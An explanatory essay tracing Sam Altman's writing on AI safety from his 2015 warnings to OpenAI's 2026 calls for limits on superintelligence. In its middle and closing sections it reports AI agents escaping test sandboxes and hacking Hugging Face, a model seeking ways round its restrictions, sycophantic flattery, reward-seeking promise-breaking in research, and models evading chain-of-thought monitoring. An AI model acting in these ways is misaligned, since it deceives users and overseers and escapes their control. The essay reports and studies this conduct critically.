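# Sam Altman's blog on AI safety, from the 2015 warning to limits on superintelligence

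## Altman's blog and the 2015 warning about machine intelligence

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2015 he was president of Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and he kept a personal blog, usually about how to found a company. That year he published a two-part post on the danger of machines more intelligent than people. He co-founded OpenAI afterwards, in December, and became its chief executive in 2019.

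Many people in the industry found the subject faintly silly. In *Technology predictions*, Altman collected confident forecasts that had failed, such as Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power. He ended the list by quoting "many otherwise smart people, 2015" as holding that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous on its face.

Since 2023, Altman has published several of his longer statements on AI safety on OpenAI's website, where he writes for the company and sometimes with colleagues. He still uses his own blog for more personal material. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house, he used it to admit past mistakes and to compare the AI industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles is a company document, but it carries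 Altman's name so prominently that TechRadar compared it to a personal mission statement.

| Date | Title | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Machine intelligence, part 1 | Personal blog |
| 2015 | Machine intelligence, part 2 | Personal blog |
| 7 December 2017 | The Merge | Personal blog (also on Medium) |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL•E 2 | Personal blog |
| 6 January 2025 | Reflections | Personal blog |
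| 9 February 2025 | Three Observations | Personal blog |
| 10 June 2025 | The Gentle Singularity | Personal blog |
| April 2026 | Post after the attack on Altman's home | Personal blog |
| February 2023 | Planning for AGI and beyond | OpenAI's site |
| December 2025 | Ten years | OpenAI's site |
| 2026 | Statement of principles | OpenAI's site |
| 30 November 2026 | People must remain in control of the future | OpenAI's site |

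Several terms recur in these posts. In 2015 Altman wrote of *superhuman machine intelligence* (SMI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. His later posts use *superintelligence* for AI far more capable than the best humans across most fields. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) acknowledged that the term AGI is weakly defined and took it to mean a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The *takeoff* is the period, slow or fast, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, could speed up the takeoff. So could a *compute overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI improve suddenly once someone applied a new method to it.

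Other terms refer to remedies. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. *Collective alignment*, Altman's phrase, means aligning AI with what people jointly want, within limits that society sets. *Iterative deployment* means gradually releasing successive AI systems to the public, so that developers and society learn from each one before the next. *Societal resilience* refers to defences outside the AI model, such as disease detection and secure software, that help society withstand harm from AI.

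### The argument of 2015

Altman had meant to write only about what to do. People who read his drafts needed convincing that there was a problem, so he added *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which opens with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...". He ranked it first because of how severe the harm could be. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to arrive but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas SMI could. He also wrote that people already feared the other major threats. A reader can accept all of this and still think extinction is improbable. Altman's only comment on the odds is in part 2, where he gives his opinion that the happy outcome, in which SMI solves many of humanity's serious problems, is "not the default case".

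Altman thought a superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would probably not care much about people either way, and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people now use. He compared this to hand washing, where people kill bacteria that are in the way but bear them no ill will.

Most machine intelligence work, Altman wrote, involves a "fitness function", something the program tries to optimise. He thought someone would probably, sooner or later, give a program the fitness function of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody does, survival is likely to be a useful subgoal of many other goals, because a machine cannot finish its task once it is switched off. Programs also often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted, which Altman says he learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. A designer therefore cannot be sure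 what a machine will do just by giving it a harmless-looking goal.

Altman also speculated that evolution will continue and that humans may disappear if they are no longer the fittest species. He called this the system working as designed, though he thought people should fight it. He doubted that survival was possible. One of his favourite answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, was that biological life always builds machine intelligence, which then destroys it. But a machine civilisation ought to be visible too, so Altman had to suppose that the machines hide "for some reason". The rest of the post does not depend on this explanation.

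The last part of Altman's argument concerns the speed of progress, which he described as a "double exponential" because people improve programs and computing power at an exponential rate, and self-improving software will also improve itself at an exponential rate. Development might look slow and then speed up suddenly, so that events quickly get out of control, or it might be so gradual that people barely notice. He did not choose between the two, and said it was hard to hold strong opinions on whether SMI was ten or a hundred years off. In part 2 he leaned towards decades and suggested estimating when a computer will have the memory and speed to simulate a human brain. He assumed that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that the average neuron fires five times a second, which gives about 500 trillion signals a second.

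Altman spends much of the post arguing that SMI may not be far off. Once a program masters chess or a quiz show, he wrote, people decide that the task never needed real intelligence, so they don't notice the progress. He also pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet do vastly more. Some neocortex researchers thought that one algorithm might underlie all intelligence, in which case SMI could be a single discovery away. He ended by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that SMI would be very dangerous but feel sure that it is impossible or remote.

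### What follows and what Altman assumed

The core of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Altman called the best thing he had seen on the topic. Bostrom named its two main steps. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Altman's post presents both theses briefly and informally, and adds the Stanford anecdote and the hand-washing comparison.

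Even if the premises are true, they show only that, for a wide range of goals, a capable machine would have some reason to keep itself running and to take resources that people need. Extinction would follow only if that reason outweighed any reasons against acting on it. The machine would have to pursue its goal without limit, give no weight to human beings, find it easier to take from people than to get what it needs elsewhere, and be strong enough to succeed. Altman argued for none of these conditions at any length.

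The argument depends most on the assumption that the program's goal has no limit. A program told to book one flight is done once the flight is booked, and seizing a power station would add nothing. (A very obsessive program might keep checking the booking forever, which is the sort of case Bostrom worried about.) The hand-washing comparison fits only a program whose goal can never be completed, such as making as much money as possible.

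In the post, Altman also conflates the score used to train a program with the goal the program ends up with. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. A trained system might likewise end up with no single overriding goal. This is only partly reassuring, because it also means that developers cannot give a system a safe goal just by choosing a safe score.

Altman's best defence is that his argument does not require every system to behave this way. If many groups build very capable machines over many years, one with an unbounded goal may be enough, and he expected somebody to try the goal "survive and reproduce" on purpose. His more modest premise, that AI systems do things their makers did not foresee, has held up well. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its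 most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Such an escape is good evidence of unpredicted behaviour, but much weaker evidence of a machine with a fixed goal and no stopping point.

The mathematics of the takeoff is less rigorous than it looks, because the product of two exponentials is another ordinary exponential: e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). If hardware and software each double in power every year, the pair improves about a thousandfold in five years, which is fast but involves no sudden acceleration. A true double exponential, such as e^(e^t), requires the growth rate itself to grow exponentially. If a system doubled in ability once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on, it would double 31 times in five years and become about two billion times better. Recursive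 self-improvement could produce such a curve only if each gain in ability sped up further research by enough, which Altman assumed it would.

Altman later estimated in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, intelligence grows linearly when resources grow exponentially, and it would grow exponentially only if resources grew double-exponentially. He added that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so the effects could still feel abrupt.

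Speed matters because, according to an early objection, people can correct the machines as they go if progress is slow. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay published the week after OpenAI's launch, explains that if AI moves gradually from below human level to above it, the world will probably end up with many AIs of about equal strength, which people can adjust until they cooperate. No single rogue system could then overpower everyone else, and the pressing worry would be who controls the AIs. The essay's reply, taken from Bostrom and others, is that there could be a "hard takeoff", in which progress is so fast that a toy system as intelligent as a cow in January is far more intelligent by February. People would not get a second try, because the first bad system would already be beyond their control.

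The dispute depends on a factual question, the shape of the curve, which Altman left open in 2015. By 2025 he believed the takeoff would be smooth, which considerably weakens Bostrom's reply. But the other possibility in the 2015 post remains, that people will barely perceive the change. Slow progress gives people time to correct a machine only if they notice that something is wrong and still understand the machine well enough to fix it.

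### From "The Merge" to the statement of 2026

At a conference in June 2015, Altman went well beyond anything in his blog post when he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015) recorded the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks from technology. The remark was half a joke, so it is poor evidence of his considered estimate. Altman also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, about ten thousand times the size of the institute's grant programme.

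By December 2017, two years into OpenAI, Altman had turned to what survival might look like. *The Merge* takes up a favourite Silicon Valley guessing game, the year in which humans and machines will become one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman thought the merge had already begun and would be gradual. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and no single person understands the algorithms behind them any longer.

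"I think a merge is probably our best-case scenario," Altman wrote. He argued that if two species both want to be the dominant one, they will fight, so it is better to be one team. He was vague about the form of the merge, which might mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The alternative was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

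Altman's hope for a human/machine merge dates from 2015, when part 2 of the earlier post named it as the most optimistic long-term outcome. But in 2015 the danger he described was a machine indifferent to people, and by 2017 it was a machine competing with them for the same thing. A merge would resolve that competition only if the merged being still cared about human interests, and Altman's own examples suggest otherwise. In 2017 he described the feed he could not stop scrolling as an early sign of the merge. Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, so if both descriptions are right, the merge began with a failure of alignment.

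Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the harsher objection that the good outcome is itself an extinction, since humanity would vanish into its successor. The objection is fair if the merge includes everybody, and Altman did write of humans designing their own descendants. It is weaker if people can refuse the merge. In 2025 Altman expected many people to go on living much as before while some chose to "plug in". He did not explain how those who refused would compete with those who accepted, though the 2017 reasoning about rival species suggests that the two groups would come into conflict.

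The extinction claim was most public in 2023. In February, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. In April, Jimenez (2023) reposted both parts of *Machine intelligence* on the forum LessWrong, surprised that so few people had read them, and called them some of the clearest accounts of the danger from anyone at an AGI company. In May, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By signing, he endorsed the seriousness of the risk, but not the indifference argument or any probability.

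None of Altman's three main posts of 2025, *Reflections*, *Three Observations* and *The Gentle Singularity*, mentions extinction. They describe other dangers: authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance, an upset in the balance of power between capital and labour, and a small misalignment doing great harm because hundreds of millions of people use the same system. These are grave, but people would be alive to deal with them. Altman may have come to think extinction less likely, or he may have decided that the head of a company with hundreds of millions of customers should use different words. The posts don't settle which, because he neither withdrew his 2015 claim nor answered it. He still put solving alignment first in his plan, which suggests he had not stopped worrying.

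In a November 2026 interview, Altman renewed his warning in a different form, saying that control of the future could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

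This argument differs from the one Altman made in 2015. The earlier danger came from a machine whose goal clashed with human survival, so successful alignment would have removed it. The later danger remains even if alignment succeeds, and it requires only a wide enough gap in understanding, not a limitless goal. Altman is also no longer fatalistic. In 2017 he thought that the advance "probably cannot be stopped", but in 2026 he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their proposed limits may retain part of the merge idea, because they apply to how far AI exceeds people and, as Constantin notes, could loosen as human abilities grow.

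## Iterative deployment: learning about safety by releasing AI

Gradual progress lets people correct AI as they go, but only if they find out what is wrong with it. Altman relies on iterative deployment to find these problems, and he has defended it in nearly every long statement on safety since 2022.

### From GPT-2 to a general strategy

The idea grew out of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it published only a smaller version because it feared malicious uses, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). That version was 8% of the size of the full model. In May, OpenAI began to call the arrangement a "staged release", and it published larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full one, MIT Technology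 Review reported. In November it released the weights of the full model, the 1.5 billion numbers that GPT-2 had learned in training. Other groups had published bigger models by then, but OpenAI wanted to give developers a complete example of a staged release.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) had already attributed the company's caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of that document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given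 what was known at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

The two accounts have different implications for future releases. If OpenAI was too nervous in 2019, it should release the next model sooner. If it was right to go slowly while it knew little, it should go slowly again whenever a model can do something new. Brundage's argument is stronger, because nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 would turn out to be fairly harmless, and OpenAI found out through the staged release.

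By April 2022 Altman was treating the practice as a general rule. In his post on DALL•E 2, a program that makes images from written descriptions, he announced a "research launch" and said he hoped to release a public product that summer. He wanted to work out with researchers and artists how to reduce the downsides, and to give people time to adapt. He gave the fullest account in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, developers should learn from weaker systems and avoid situations where they have "one shot to get it right".

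Altman's confidence in gradual release grew after that. In *Reflections*, in January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI still believed it was "the best way to make an AI system safe". A month later, in *Three Observations*, he said OpenAI launched products "early and often" partly so that society and the technology could develop together. By December, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he ranked iterative deployment among the company's best decisions and said the once controversial strategy had become the industry standard. The strategy's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe, because early release also brings in customers and money, so companies would probably do it even if it were not safe.

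### The loop and what it assumes

In Altman's strategy, a developer releases a system, observes how people use and misuse it, and corrects the faults, while schools, companies and governments adjust to what the system can do. The developer then releases a more capable system and repeats the process.

Altman gives three arguments for iterative deployment: developers learn things they could not learn in a laboratory, society adapts, and earlier progress avoids a compute overhang.

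Decent evidence supports the claim about developers. OpenAI gave outside programmers access to its language models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that its existing tests had limitations it had not known about. But such lessons help only if the fault shows up in ordinary use, somebody notices it, and the developer can still change the system. The next system must also be similar enough to the current one for the lesson to apply.

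Whether society adapts is harder to test. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand and regulate AI, and lets people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. But ChatGPT's use has grown faster than most legislatures act. It went from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million in little over a year, according to Altman's *Reflections*, and had reached 500 million by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

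Releases also affect the pace of later AI development. The launch of ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on language models across the industry, which left society less time to prepare for later models. Altman knew this could happen. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

### The compute overhang

In the same 2023 post, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and the takeoff to be slow. If AGI comes sooner, less unused computing power will have piled up, so the takeoff is less likely to be sudden.

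Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for AI grows fourfold every year. Two developers have the same new method. One uses all the available computing power to train a model with it each year, while the other holds the method back for three years.

| Year | Compute available | Increase for the developer who trains yearly | Increase for the developer who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
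| 0 | 1 | Starting point | Starting point |
| 1 | 4 | 4 times | None |
| 2 | 16 | 4 times | None |
| 3 | 64 | 4 times | 64 times |

Both developers end up with the same system, but the one who trains every year can stop and examine two intermediate versions on the way. If a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it, as Altman estimated in *Three Observations*, a 64-fold increase in resources adds only as much intelligence as three ordinary fourfold steps, since log 64 = 3 × log 4.

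This is an argument for building AI early, which is different from releasing it early. A developer could avoid an overhang by training a model every year and studying it in private, without ever selling it.

The argument also leaves out that AI companies cause much of the growth in computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computing power would only double each year if nobody sold AI products, but quadruples because the products attract investment. If a method were held back for three years, the computing power available to it would grow 8-fold without products and 64-fold with them. In this example, early release would have created most of the overhang it was meant to prevent. OpenAI itself contributes to this growth. In September 2025, Altman announced that he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

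Altman could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang, because OpenAI trains and runs models on them as soon as they arrive. That is a fair point about existing methods. But if somebody discovers a much better method, a company can switch chips from serving customers to training, so a larger stock of chips makes a larger jump possible.

The claim holds up best as a warning to a single developer that is thinking of pausing while everyone else goes on buying chips, but it is a poor reason for that developer to buy as many chips as it can. One commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* thought Altman "clearly biased" about the overhang but possibly right, depending on how far people can control the pace of progress. That seems to be the crux, because if governments or developers could slow the growth of computing power along with the research, waiting would have a much smaller downside.

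### Sora, GPT-4o and the agents that got out

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Three days later Altman announced that rightsholders would get finer control over how users could generate their characters, including the power to forbid it, and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed it. He wrote that the company had discussed the matter at length before the launch, but with a product out it could "do more than just theorize".

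The feedback loop worked well here, but the conditions were easy. Rightsholders know what they own and complain promptly. The problem was also easy to foresee, since Sora already had an opt-in rule for the likenesses of real people. In his launch post, Altman raised a slower danger, that the app might prove addictive. His test, which could not be run in three days, was whether most users, looking back over six months, would feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said that if the app failed and OpenAI could not fix it, the company would discontinue the service.

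On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model try too hard to please, and feedback was part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

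The Decoder reported that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" ratings from users. People like agreeable answers, so training on the ratings rewarded agreement. The case partly supports iterative deployment, because OpenAI found the fault quickly and could reverse it. But it also shows that a developer can learn the wrong thing from its users. If the flattery had been subtler, OpenAI might have kept mistaking the high ratings for success. Social media feeds, which Altman has used as an example of misaligned AI, also give too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

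The agent incidents of 2026 don't fit the loop well, because the harm came before any release. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Altman called the breach "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

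CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. One of the company's teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how much it mattered. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. Its investigation later found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running, but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

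The private experiment was therefore more dangerous than the public product would have been. A model that can act on its own and look for ways to escape poses a risk from training and testing onward, before the release that begins Altman's loop. OpenAI responded by calling the incident a "warning shot", pausing some training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin reported a further escape in September, which suggests that one round of correction was not enough.

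A better example came from the same summer. OpenAI's staff had limited access to a model designed to work on a problem for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It published this on 20 July, the day its investigators linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The episode is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss. But all the users worked for OpenAI, so it supports small, closely watched trials much more than public launches.

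### Failures that come too late to learn from

Zvi Mowshowitz made the main objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the company's 2025 document. OpenAI had argued that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Mowshowitz agrees that, with proper precautions, releasing models does more good than harm for now. He doubts this will last, because even steady progress can take AI past a point where the old precautions stop working.

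OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports his view. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way round it. Years of watching the earlier models would have taught OpenAI little about this behaviour. The company had partly conceded this in 2025, when it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

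Mowshowitz also worries about irreversible mistakes. He argues that it is strange for a developer who is unsure whether a release is safe to respond by releasing, and stranger still if the system might then escape control. He would let developers be bolder with models that stay on their own computers, because they can switch those off, but no one can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. He thinks iterative deployment is a good strategy only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop".

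OpenAI relies on layers of safeguards, so that the worst failures can happen only if every layer fails at once. If four independent safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, together they miss only one in ten thousand. Mowshowitz expects the failures to be linked, because the skill that gets a model past one safeguard will mostly get it past the others. If they were perfectly linked, the four together would still miss one in ten.

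There may also be less time to learn. Altman wrote in 2023 that even a takeoff that starts slowly would probably be fast in its final stages, and in *The Gentle Singularity* he imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, if people took three months to find and fix a fault, research would meanwhile advance as much as it now does in two and a half years.

Mowshowitz suspects that iterative deployment is mainly a business decision that also happens to be good for safety at present. The safety argument could still be right, but a company that earns money from each release will find it hard to recognise a release it should not make, so it ought to decide beforehand what would make it stop. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman promised to change course significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but he named no threshold. The 2025 document is more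 specific about what OpenAI might do instead, such as restricting a model to trusted users or releasing only tools that the model has developed. It leaves the hard trade-offs to the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks.

Altman replied in November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. He described the agent break-ins, which had by then reached several companies and some government systems, as part of a learning process. He argued that facing reality is the only way anyone knows to make AI safe, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 citing the New York Times. He is right that theory alone has not produced a safe model and that tests miss things, and Mowshowitz never proposed doing without experience. But Mowshowitz asked about failures that leave no second chance, and Altman's reply works only for failures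 that people can recover from.

Altman had come closer to an answer in October, when he said that the world should accept some "bad things" from AI but not "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* that the acceptable risks included misuse, scams and hacks. The division is sensible because trial and error suits harms that people can repair. But somebody has to tell the two kinds of harm apart in advance, and Altman's case for iterative deployment began with how badly experts predict AI.

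His other answer is societal resilience. In *Our principles*, Altman presented it as an expansion of iterative deployment, arguing that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. If a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models get better at attacking software, defenders should use them to secure open-source programs and critical infrastructure. This meets part of the objection, because defences already in place can make a first failure survivable. They also help against models that OpenAI doesn't control. But defences take time to build, and they would do little against a system that had already escaped control and could work around them.

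Altman wrote that, as well as resilience, OpenAI needs to make the systems themselves safe, and that there may be periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. He could imagine trading some of users' freedom for more resilience. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that at the DealBook Summit he called the race between developers a bad thing and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". Twelve days after the summit, he and Brockman called for developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, which would mean that some of the learning happens before the next system exists.

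## The Gentle Singularity's plan: solve alignment, then distribute superintelligence

*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published on his own blog in June 2025, describes where he thinks iterative deployment should lead. He tentatively suggests that something like the best path forward is to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely.

### A takeoff that people can live through

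Altman opened the essay by claiming that "the takeoff has started". He pointed to systems that are smarter than people in many ways, and to scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive. AI tools were also helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", because people were still doing the research and AI only sped it up. He expected other feedback loops to add to this one. Income from AI was already paying for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots.

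Altman nevertheless thought that living through all this would feel "impressive but manageable". He argued that people adapt. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a novel. He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind wherever you stand. If something doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold over any ten years, so no single year stands out as the singularity.

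That is correct, but people can fall behind even when progress is smooth. Suppose AI doubles in capability every year and society needs two years to adjust. Society is then always ready for AI a quarter as capable as the AI it has. If research speeds up tenfold, as Altman imagined it might, capability doubles twenty times in those two years, growing about a millionfold. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman admitted society and the economy would need more time to adapt than he had first thought. He was explaining why the economic boom would come later than he had expected, but slow adaptation is also a reason to doubt that a fast takeoff would be manageable.

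Mowshowitz, who wrote the main objection to iterative deployment, replied to the essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). He argued that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or to a competitor far more capable than they are. He also pointed out that Altman promised little when he wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. People did both in 1000 BCE, so the forecast means little more than that people will still be alive.

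One of Altman's forecasts came true. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which threw the mathematics world into disarray. Slate Star Codex had used a proof of the same hypothesis in its 2015 illustration of a hard takeoff. The actual proof came almost eleven years after that essay, which so far favours Altman's prediction of smoother progress.

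### What solving alignment would involve

Altman's first step is to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This goal combines several problems, and solving one would do little to solve the others.

Altman's example is the social media feed, whose algorithm understands very well what will keep someone scrolling tonight, but exploits something in the brain that overrides what the same person wants in the long term. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the example gave the wrong impression, because he worried more that developers would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Mowshowitz added that feeds are already aligned with the companies that run them, and that everyone knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why companies don't do it. On this view, the feed is mainly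 a failure of incentives, which better alignment research would not fix.

OpenAI faced the same problem when it launched Sora. Altman promised to help users achieve their long-term goals and to let them say what they wanted to see. But he wrote that if someone truly wants to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI will help with that. This is a reasonable way to avoid paternalism, but it leaves the company with no way to tell a long-term preference from a strong short-term one.

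Collective wants are harder still, because a group may not have a consistent preference. If three voters rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every policy loses a majority vote to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Aligning AI with what people jointly want therefore requires someone to choose a rule for combining their wishes, and that choice is political. Altman proposed that society set "broad bounds" and leave users free within them, and he said the conversation about those bounds should start soon. Mowshowitz complained that Altman called for the conversation while avoiding it himself. In April 2026 OpenAI did publish a blueprint on superintelligence, and Altman joined a discussion of why the public debate needed to begin.

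The guarantee is also a problem, because testing cannot provide one. If a developer runs a million independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

### How far alignment has got

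Recent evidence suggests that it may not. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's actions and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do the task as intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's actions which of these it has learned.

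Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

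gap = rate(grader wants it, others don't) − rate(others want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The researchers applied the test to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

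They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can finish its task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of breaking the promise were therefore about twice as high with the task-completion documents as with the honesty documents in the early version, and 68 times as high in the late one.

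These versions had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks promises. The trend was also mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it worked well when that party was the grader or OpenAI's leaders, but less well when it was users. The 9% is more troubling for Altman's guarantee, though, because a developer who tested the late model while it expected honesty to score well would find that it nearly always kept its promises.

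OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar account in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He distinguished goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do its task, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Developers can reward good behaviour, but that behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against the values they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct, but later training on very hard tasks may teach it to bend those principles.

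Pachocki also reported progress: GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's main check on its models, reading their written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

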